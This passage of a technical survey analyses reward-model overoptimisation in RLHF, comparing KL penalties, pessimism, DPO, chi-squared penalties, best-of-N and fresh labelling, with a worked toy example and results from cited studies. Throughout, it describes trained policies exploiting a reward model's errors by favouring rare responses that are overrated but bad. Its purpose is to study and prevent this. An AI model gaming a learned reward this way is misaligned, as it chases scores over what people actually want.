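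## Whether a penalty for leaving the reference policy can replace pessimism

Exact pessimism is hard to compute, so developers usually use the KL penalty instead. If the penalty keeps the policy among responses that π_ref often gives, the reward model may only need to be accurate on pairs drawn from π_ref.

Model 3 tests this idea, because its only error is on D, which π_ref produces once in a thousand responses. The table shows the policy that maximises the penalised learned reward, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β), for several penalty weights β.

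| β | Probability of D | KL divergence from π_ref | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.38 | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| 0.7 | 4.6% | 0.68 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 1.26 | 2.13 | 1.38 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 6.2 | 3.85 | −0.79 |

A strong enough penalty helps. At the best weight, β ≈ 0.7, the true reward is twice that of π_ref. As β falls further, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward drops, and at β = 0.25 the policy is much worse than the one it started from. With correct rewards, β = 0.25 would have given a true reward of 1.88. The policy from pessimistic training did better than any of these, since it always chose A and earned 2.

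The penalty is weak against D because it depends on the logarithm of a response's rarity. D overtakes B when (4 − 1.8)/β exceeds log(0.3/0.001), which happens when β falls below 0.39. If π_ref gave D a million times less often, this threshold would fall only to 0.11.

### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Song and colleagues distinguish global from local coverage. Global coverage, or all-policy coverage, requires the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) to be at most C for every policy π and response y. C must then be at least the number of possible responses, which is astronomical for text. Local coverage requires this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref.

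They prove that local coverage is enough for RLHF if the learned rewards are bounded. If every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R′/β. The policy's loss in the penalised objective is at most a constant times C·√ε, where ε is the reward model's mean squared error under π_ref and C is the local coverage constant for that KL bound.

But C can still be huge. If a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that π_ref gives once in 10²⁰, the KL divergence rises by only about 0.4, but the density ratio for that response is 10¹⁸. For model 3 at β = 1, shifting the learned rewards to lie between −2 and 2 gives a KL limit of 4. A policy within that limit can give D about 67% of the time, so C is about 670, not much below the global value of 1,000.

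The form of the trained policy gives a tighter limit. If the learned rewards for a prompt span a range R, the policy gives no response more than exp(R/β) times as often as π_ref does. The same limit applies to any group of responses, such as those that invent a citation. A group whose probability under π_ref is far below exp(−R/β) therefore stays rare, however badly the reward model overrates it.

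The labels then need to cover only the more common groups, which takes at least roughly exp(R/β) labelled responses. With n labelled responses, β should therefore be at least about R/log n. For model 3, the learned rewards span 4 and the 500 pairs contain 1,000 responses, so this rule of thumb gives a β of 0.58, close to the best value of 0.7.

At the β of 0.01 to 0.02 reported for InstructGPT, even a reward range of 1 would require more than 10²¹ labelled responses. The comparison is rough because of the reward scale, but a penalty this weak can't protect the policy. More likely, training stops before reaching the optimum, or the reward model extrapolates well to responses annotators haven't seen.

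### Why direct preference optimisation is less protected

DPO fits the policy directly to the labelled pairs, with β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as its learned reward. In theory, this gives the same policy as RLHF if the learned reward is accurate on every response. With partial coverage, the two methods can produce completely different policies.

Suppose there are three possible responses, and π_ref gives the first two but never the third. The labels determine how much more often the policy should give the first response than the second, but not how much probability the two should have in total. DPO can therefore move any share of that total to the third response without changing the likelihood of any label.

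Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even under a stronger assumption that rules out most of this freedom. They assume that the learned rewards, not just their differences, are close to the true ones under π_ref. If both learned rewards are too low by a small e, the third response can still receive a probability of 1 − exp(−e/β), which is 18% when e = 0.01 and β = 0.05. The KL divergence from π_ref is then infinite, so the penalised objective is minus infinity.

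RLHF avoids this failure because it uses the policy's own responses to estimate the KL divergence. Once the policy gives the third response, the penalty outweighs any finite reward. In DPO, the penalty affects only responses in the labelled data.

Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds the missing penalty to DPO. At each step, it computes the usual DPO loss on labelled pairs, then samples new, unlabelled responses from the current policy and uses them to reduce the KL divergence.

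They tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49.0, compared with 44.4% and 69.0 for DPO. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO. In general chat, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

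These results show that it matters where the penalty applies, but not that the KL penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. At a KL divergence of 49, a typical response may be about 10²¹ times as likely under the trained policy as under π_ref. PPO, which uses a separate reward model, also achieved higher win rates than HyPO.

### Low average error with high regret

The guarantee for RLHF depends on bounded rewards. Without a bound, the reward model can overrate a rare bad response enough to overcome any fixed KL penalty, while its average error barely changes. Suppose π_ref gives a bad response with probability q, and every other response has a learned reward of 0. The trained policy gives the bad response half the time once its learned reward reaches β·log(1/q). If its true reward is −1 and β = 1, the learned reward must reach 13.8 when q is one in a million, which adds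 about 0.0002 to the mean squared error. When q is one in a billion, the learned reward must reach 20.7, which adds only 0.0000005.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret. However, for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret. They show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for leaving the reference policy.

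The two halves of their result are compatible. In the four-response example, π_ref gives D with probability 0.001, so an error of 5 on D adds 0.025 to the mean squared error on single responses. A mean squared error below 0.001 would rule out any error larger than 1 on D. For text, some responses are so rare that no achievable mean squared error would rule out a large error on them.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies how the exponential in the trained policy changes which errors matter. The weight of an error on response y is proportional to π_ref(y) during evaluation, but to π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) under the trained policy. Model 3's squared error on D is always 25, but its contribution to the average rises from 0.025 under π_ref to 0.43 under the trained policy at β = 1 and 23 at β = 0.25.

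Training the reward model with matching weights seems like a natural remedy. Higuchi and colleagues consider weights based on the observed reward and weights based on an earlier reward model's scores. They bound the loss in true reward caused by errors in the learned reward by

(2M/β) · 𝒟 · (root mean square reward error under the training weights),

where M is the largest absolute true reward. 𝒟 measures how well the weighted data cover a path of policies that starts at the one trained on the true reward and ends at the one trained on the learned reward.

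Model 3 shows why both ends of the path matter. At β = 0.25, weights based on the true reward give D a share of about three in 100 million, because D is a bad response. Fitting with those weights would barely correct D's score, yet the trained policy gives D 93% of the time. Weights based on model 3's own scores would emphasise D, but they can't replace missing labels. They also make the fit noisier by concentrating it on a few examples. When an earlier reward model sets the weights, Higuchi and colleagues' bound contains an extra factor that can grow quickly as β falls.

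Their analysis gives a range of safe values for β. A lower β brings the policy closer to one that gives only the best responses, but it also amplifies the reward model's errors. They derive this for a simplified problem in which inputs are Gaussian, the reward depends on one hidden direction, and the labels are noisy scores instead of comparisons. The numerical rates therefore don't apply to language models, although the exponential weighting does.

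### Measured overoptimisation

Researchers observed this trade-off in language models before most of the theory existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses that the large model had labelled. They could then optimise a policy against a small model and measure the true reward at every stage.

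In almost every run, the true reward first rose and then fell while the learned reward continued to rise. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the true reward:

- Best-of-N sampling: d·(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the reward model's size and the amount of data. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

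Larger reward models and more labels delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but using four times as much data did, which suggests the problem was too little information rather than too little training. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

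Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty directly. Stronger penalties made the true reward level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence the true reward was the same with and without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did increase the learned reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between learned and true reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

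In Model 3, changing β moves the policy along a single curve, on which the true reward rises from 0.74 to 1.56 and then falls to −0.79. The penalty determines where the policy stops on that curve, while pessimism leads to a policy that is not on it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern without a separate reward model. It fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A correction that discouraged long answers did not prevent the fall in win rates and may have made it worse.

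Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of labels to the formula. In their model, responses have independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation s, each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant, and annotators compare M pairs chosen in advance. Any policy with a KL divergence of at most K can then improve on the reference policy by at most

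s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

A suitable choice of pairs and reward model achieves this up to constants. The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels, which is consistent with the rule that β should be at least about R/log n. Ten times as many labels justify raising the KL limit by about 2.3.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The highest true reward grew roughly as √log M, both for best-of-N and for an approximation to the KL-regularised policy. This fitted much better than growth proportional to M or √M, but for the smallest reward model, growth proportional to log M fitted about equally well. They reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy, so the experiments don't test whether reinforcement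 learning follows the same rule.

The upper limit applies to pessimistic methods too, but this doesn't show that a well-chosen KL limit is as good as pessimism. The reward model in Aouad and colleagues' proof already avoids systematically overrating the responses that the policy selects, which pessimism would otherwise have to correct. It gives each response its expected reward given the labels, so a response that no annotator has seen gets an average score. Maximum likelihood, by contrast, gave D a score of 4 because of one lucky comparison.

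### A penalty on the density ratio itself

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. Up to constants, this divergence is the average density ratio,

C(π) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)], with y from π.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. For the policy that moved 1% of its probability to a response that π_ref gives with probability 10⁻²⁰, the KL divergence is about 0.4 and C(π) is about 10¹⁶.

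The square root of C(π) is the factor by which Tang and colleagues limit the growth of the reward model's error when the policy changes. For pairs, with ε² as the mean squared pair error under π_ref, the limit is

E|δ(y, y′)| ≤ ε·√C(π), where y comes from π and y′ from π_ref.

Suppose training maximises the learned reward minus β·C(π). The regret against any comparator policy π* then has three parts:

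1. The error on π* relative to π_ref is at most ε·√C(π*).
2. The penalty on π* can make training prefer another policy, which costs at most β·C(π*).
3. The error on the final policy π̂ is at most ε·√C(π̂), but π̂ has also paid a penalty of β·C(π̂). The difference is at most ε²/(4β), whatever C(π̂) is.

Choosing β = ε/(2·√C(π*)) gives

**regret ≤ 2ε·√C(π*).**

As with pessimism, the bound no longer depends on the final policy's coverage. The reward model still needs only a low average error on pairs from π_ref, and π_ref has to cover only the comparator policy. The third step doesn't work with a KL penalty, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still have a huge C(π̂).

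The penalised policy also has a different shape. It gives each response with probability π_ref(y)·max(r̂(y) − λ, 0)/(2β), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. A high score therefore increases a response's probability linearly instead of exponentially. For model 3:

| β for the chi-squared penalty | Probability of D | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 1.84 |
| 0.05 | 2.4% | 1.81 |
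| 0.01 | 11% | 1.67 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 0.49 |

Because values of β aren't comparable between the two penalties, the fair comparison is between their best results, which are 1.84 for the chi-squared penalty and 1.56 for the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty is also much easier to tune, since reducing β from 0.25 to 0.05 lowers its result by only 0.03.

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a KL penalty can fail. For a single prompt, π_ref gives a decent response, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The remaining response has reward 0. About 14% of datasets contain neither rare response, so the reward model may rate the rare response with reward 0 highest. A cautious policy would still give the decent response.

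If β is below 1/(2·log n), the KL-regularised policy gives the bad rare response at least as often as the decent one. A larger β can work in this example, but it loses more reward on other prompts. If two equally common responses differ in reward by β, the policy chooses the worse one 27% of the time. If β stays above 1/(2·log n), this loss shrinks only as 1/log n, while a chi-squared penalty can reduce both losses as 1/√n. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that no choice of β works for DPO. They also show that adding an imitation term to DPO, a common attempt at pessimism, has the same weakness unless the set of possible policies is convex.

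Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log z, where z is the density ratio, with z + log z. This combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. With rewards between 0 and R, the policy that maximises the true reward under the combined penalty has a density ratio of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 21 instead of 500 million.

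χPO's regret falls as √(C(π*)/n) if β is tuned to the comparator policy. C(π*) is unknown in practice, and without it the guarantee is proportional to C(π*) instead of its square root. The bound also has a factor of exp(2R) from the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators' preferences don't follow any reward, Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single best policy is no longer enough for any method.

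On TL;DR summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge, χPO was much less sensitive to its settings than DPO:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO performed about equally at DPO's standard setting, one pass with β = 0.05. χPO did better under weak penalties and long training, where it prevented collapse, as the theory predicts. Developers who can already tune DPO well may gain little from χPO.

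### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N limits the density ratio without an explicit penalty. It can return a response y only if y is among the N samples, which happens with probability at most N·π_ref(y), so no response can become more than N times as likely as under the reference policy.

With model 3, best-of-N returns D whenever D is among the samples. At N = 20, D is sampled 2% of the time, A appears in most batches, and the mean true reward is 1.92. The mean falls to 1.71 at N = 100 and 0.10 at N = 1,000. The N = 20 policy has a KL divergence of about 1.8, higher than that of the KL-regularised policy at β = 0.5, but it returns D 2% of the time instead of 15%, so policies with equal KL divergences can carry very different risks.

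Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. Let ε² now be the reward model's mean squared error on single responses from π_ref, and R the range of rewards. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret against a comparator policy π* is at most

R·C(π*)/N + ε·√N.

As N grows, the first term falls because the samples are more likely to include a response as good as π*'s, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. The second term follows from the limit on the density ratio, since C(π) is at most N for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues prove that this term can't be removed, because on some problems the regret grows as ε·√N.

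If C(π*) and R are constants, choosing N well limits the regret of best-of-N to the order of ε^(2/3), while a better method could achieve the order of ε. For an error of 0.001, these rates are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors. Best-of-N can match the better rate if no response is much more likely under π* than under π_ref, but this is a stronger condition than a small average density ratio.

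Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty when the model answers a prompt, without any further training:

1. Sample N responses from π_ref and score them with the reward model.
2. Use the scores to estimate the threshold λ in the chi-squared policy.
3. Consider responses from π_ref one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(r̂(y) − λ, 0), and return the first one accepted.

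With a well-chosen β, its regret is at most of order ε·√C(π*), which matches the best possible rate. The guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, because N affects only the computation, while β sets the level of caution. About R/β samples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas sampling from the KL-regularised policy in the same way could take exp(R/β).

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions with N = 8,192. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest of four reward models reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 5.6%. InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which was within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 12.4%.

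Many of the other differences were not statistically significant either. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because that method used its best β while best-of-N used a fixed and very large N. Huang and colleagues suspect the tasks were too simple to show a larger difference. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two coverage conditions are the same for the best policy, and best-of-N should already be close to optimal.

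### What density ratios leave out

The chi-squared penalty gives the same kind of guarantee as exact pessimism, but it can be far more cautious because it doesn't account for the reward model's ability to generalize from similar responses.

In the earlier example, the best policy's responses are on average three standard deviations more detailed than π_ref's, and pessimism has a concentrability coefficient of about 2.1. If both policies' features are Gaussian with the same variance, C(π*) is exp(9), or about 8,100, and its square root is 90. A guarantee based on the density ratio then needs about 1,800 times as many labels as the guarantee for pessimism. With 768 such features, C(π*) would be exp(6,912).

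The extra caution is worthwhile if the reward stops being linear beyond the labelled responses, but it makes the guarantee useless for policies whose responses differ greatly from π_ref's. For those policies, developers need either a reward model they trust to extrapolate or new labels on the responses the policies now produce.

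## Whether labelled pairs must follow the policy as it moves

In theory, a reward model can learn far more from pairs from the current policy than from pairs from π_ref. But new labels cost money and interrupt training, so developers need to know how much these labels help in practice.

Experiments on this question often mix two changes. One is to sample new responses from the current policy and score them with the existing reward model. The other is to have annotators, or a model standing in for them, compare the new responses. Papers call both "online" or "on-policy" training, but only new comparisons add information about what people prefer.

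*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Bai and colleagues with first collecting new comparisons as the policy changed, in 2022, because reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes weekly batches of comparisons between responses from the latest model. Meta collected them because a reward model quickly loses accuracy when the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

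### New responses, same reward model

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 1,000 chat prompts. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, picked the best and the worst as a training pair. The runs differed in how many training steps passed before the latest policy replaced the one writing the responses. A second test, on mathematics, used an automatic check of the final answer instead of the reward model. The chat columns show win rates on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with reference answers and corrects for length.

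| Steps between refreshes | Chat, GPT-4 as judge | Chat, GPT-4o as judge | Mathematics (Math500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| Never refreshed | 53.2% | 38.3% | 53.7% |
| 100 | – | – | 58.9% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 60.7% | – |
| 1 | 83.1% | 60.1% | 58.7% |

Refreshing the responses occasionally helped a lot, about as much as refreshing them at every step. Outdated labels can't explain the improvement, because the chat runs all used the same reward model and the mathematics runs had no reward model that could go out of date.

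An earlier paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap using four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline method trained the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The online method trained a preference model on the same comparisons, then used it to label new pairs from the current policy. At equal KL divergence from the starting policy, the online method generally won more comparisons, as judged by a separate "golden" preference model that stood in for people.

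Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations, and none accounted for the gap convincingly:

- The fixed data might cover too narrow a range of responses.
- The responses in the fixed data might be too poor.
- Offline policies might be worse at telling good responses from bad ones. In fact they were better at this than the online policies, but wrote worse responses.
- The loss function might be at fault, but the gap persisted when they replaced the usual loss, which contrasts two responses, with one that doesn't.
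- The policies might be too small, but larger ones didn't remove the gap.

What did improve offline training was fixed data from a model close to the starting policy, which imitates the first stage of online training.

A plausible reason is that training on fixed pairs doesn't constrain responses outside the dataset, a weakness already seen in DPO. New samples let the reward model score those responses too, much as HyPO's samples let the KL penalty apply to them.

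The benefit also depends on how often π_ref already gives the best responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared training methods on small artificial problems and two chat datasets. They found that sampling from the current policy mattered most when π_ref rarely gave the best responses, and that fixed data could be enough when it gave them often.

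### New labels for the reward model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested new labels at equal labelling cost. They trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 varied prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the annotators' choices and judged the final policies on 1,000 new prompts.

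The offline method took every labelled pair from the initial model. The periodic method switched to the latest policy's responses after every 25,600 labels, then retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points, using all the labels so far. Both methods used the same training rules, and the periodic method reached higher win rates. This is good evidence that, for the same number of labels, some of the labelled pairs should come from later policies.

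The paper's main result is much larger, but it can't all be attributed to new labels. Its best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method's performance at 200,000. At 20,000 labels, the periodic method hasn't yet switched policies. The best method updated both models after every 64 labels, chose the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain, and used a different rule for training the policy. Extrapolating from fitted curves, Asghari and colleagues also project that by the time the best method had collected a million labels, the offline method would need a thousand times as many to match it.

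Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even though they kept receiving new labels on the current policy's responses. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat any response it has sampled. Long training runs can therefore also fail for reasons other than an inaccurate reward model.

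Wolf and colleagues studied the reward model more directly, over four rounds of labelling. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled 1,000 pairs from the latest policy, and they trained a much smaller reward model on the results. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO, restarting from the same initial model each time. They also used the large reward model to measure the true reward.

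In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. A reward model trained only on the 1,000 labels from the fourth round avoided this collapse. Since the first round had the same number of labels, the newer pairs were probably more useful. Training on 1,000 labels sampled from all four rounds did slightly better, and training on all 4,000 did best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

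Reaching the fourth round takes 4,000 labels even if the reward model uses only the last 1,000, so the comparison doesn't match the number of labels collected. It lacks a control reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the initial policy. Using all the labels could help partly because there are more of them. Gao and colleagues found that more labels reduce overoptimisation even when every pair comes from the initial policy.

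When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous policy instead of restarting, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Its responses had become less varied, so it was less likely to produce the better ones that training on new labels could reinforce. New labels work best if developers either collect them before the policy is badly overoptimised or restart it.

### When fixed pairs win

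Pairs from the current policy can also be worse than fixed ones. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds. The fixed pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by many models, and the fresh pairs came from the model in training. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

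| Model | Before training | Fixed pairs | Fresh pairs | Fixed, then fixed | Fixed, then fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% |

Llama-3 did better with fresh pairs in both rounds, while Phi-2 did better with fixed pairs in both. Zephyr did better with fixed pairs in the first round and fresh pairs in the second. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and benefits from its own responses once they are good enough.

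A weak model's own pairs may be uninformative, as responses A to D show. A policy that gives C 95% of the time pairs C with itself in about 90% of comparisons, and labelling those pairs provides no information. Pairs written by other models might include A, so changing the source of the responses in this experiment also changes their quality and diversity. The experiment also trains the policy directly on the pairs, so it doesn't test how accurate a separate reward model would be.

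The size of the reward gap is another confound. Melikidze and colleagues found that DPO learned best from pairs with a large gap, and training tends to make a policy's responses more alike. Fresh pairs could therefore look worse simply because their responses are too similar. If developers sample many responses and select the best and worst, fresh pairs could look better because of the selection. The periodic and offline methods of Asghari and colleagues avoid this selection effect, since both sample pairs without selecting for a large gap.

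Mixing old and new pairs is cheaper than judging new pairs throughout training, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes can be expensive. The paper describes generating a single batch from the policy before training starts or resumes, then adding it to existing data. The bound that Tang, Chen and He proved shows that even a modest share of new responses limits the reward model's error on the policy that generated them, though this protection weakens as training continues.

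In most of these experiments, the judge that labels the new pairs also decides which policy is better. This is reasonable in a simulation, where the judge defines the true reward, but it makes the labels correct by definition, apart from random noise. Human annotators may misjudge a new kind of response, such as a persuasive answer with a subtle error. If they overrate D, their new labels on D will repeat the mistake, and the same people will see an improvement when they evaluate the policy. Results can also vary considerably between judges. In the chat test by Lanchantin and colleagues, refreshing the responses at every step raised the win rate by 30 points with GPT-4 as the judge and by 22 with GPT-4o.

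### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to make old comparisons more relevant to the current policy π without collecting new ones. They multiply each pair's contribution to the reward model's loss by

**w(y, y′) = π(y)·π(y′) / [π_ref(y)·π_ref(y′)].**

A pair gets more weight if the current policy π is more likely than π_ref to produce it. If π_ref can produce every response that π can, the weighted loss on average equals the loss on new pairs from π.

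This correction addresses errors from a reward model that is too simple. Suppose people like more detail up to a point, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. Without the correction, the line fits the moderately detailed responses that π_ref usually writes. As the policy adds detail, the correction's weights shift the fit towards the most detailed labelled responses, where extra detail helps less. With enough labels, a reward model that could represent the true reward exactly would not need the correction.

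Reweighting can't supply missing information. In model 3, it would only give D's lucky win over C more influence, whereas new comparisons could correct the mistake.

Exact weights also vary too much to use on long responses, because a few pairs would dominate the fit. The paper's error bound is proportional to the largest weight, so it becomes useless if density ratios are as large as the exp(25), about 70 billion, that Ye and colleagues estimated. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become 70 billion times as likely then gets at most about 2.5% more weight.

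Their full method alternates between retraining the reward model and training the policy. After each round, the KL penalty also measures distance from the latest policy instead of π_ref. They tested it on Reddit summaries and a chatbot task, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork, both labelling the original pairs and judging the results. Without any new labels, three rounds gave these win rates against reference responses:

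| Task and model | Standard method | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The standard method was PPO, except for the largest model, which used GRPO, a related algorithm. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of Skywork as the labeller and judge, the gain was similar, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

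Reweighting probably isn't responsible for most of this gain. In a single-run test with Pythia 1B, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the KL penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. Tuning β in standard PPO also helped, but didn't match the full method. Because the weights are so close to equal, even the last four points may come partly from retraining itself, since a policy that exploits one reward model's mistakes may not be able to exploit those of a newly trained one. Retraining with equal weights would test this, but the ablation doesn't include it.

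### Giving the reward model the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A small added module combines these with the reward model's own representation of the response. After each policy update, R2M trains only this module and the final scoring layer, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole reward model.

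R2M uses no new human labels. It treats the response with the highest learned reward as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser, then trains on that pair. If the reward model overrates D, D becomes the winner and the update reinforces the error. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores.

R2M still improved the policies in tests with an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring layer gave 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, which suggests that the hidden states contain useful information and don't just add capacity to the reward model. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved from 75.3% to 81.6%.

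It is less clear that R2M works by keeping up with the policy. The reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, but Huang and colleagues measured this on UltraFeedback's fixed test pairs, not on the current policy's responses. Under a KL penalty, widening the differences between scores has the same effect as reducing β, and policies trained with R2M did move further from π_ref. Some of the improvement could therefore come from stronger optimisation. R2M is a promising way to use existing information better, but it can't replace annotators when the reward model's scores don't match what people want.

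### Reward models that don't need to follow the policy

A fixed reward can remain accurate if it judges a property that means the same thing for every policy, such as whether an answer is correct. The best recent evidence comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). Agnihotri and Kapoor adapted a 27-billion-parameter language model to estimate the probability that a mathematics answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the adapted model and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B.

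During training, 25,600 of the policy's answers were checked against an answer key that the reward model had no access to. The calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074. A baseline that used the same underlying model but took the probabilities from its next-word predictions had an error of 0.141. The average reward also stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the reward model.

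The trained policy also did well. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. The labelled data contained none of this policy's answers, so labelled pairs don't always have to follow the policy as it moves.

But both rewards were fixed, so the comparison doesn't show whether new labels would have helped. The experiment also covers only 100 training steps, with one run per reward. Calibration across all prompts can hide errors among answers to the same prompt, and training responds to those errors. When exactly one of eight answers was correct, the calibrated reward ranked it first only 59% of the time, though that is well above the 12.5% expected by chance.

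*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found a similar pattern in longer runs. It applied a frozen critic, a model that scores responses, to samples of 1,024 responses from successive stages of training. In most runs, the critic's ability to rank good responses above bad ones did not decline significantly. The exception was a run in which the policy almost stopped finishing its responses, a situation absent from the critic's training. Even in the other runs, the score that best separated good responses from bad ones varied between 0.33 and 0.64. A reward model can therefore keep ranking responses correctly while its scores drift, and this drift matters if training depends on the size of the scores.

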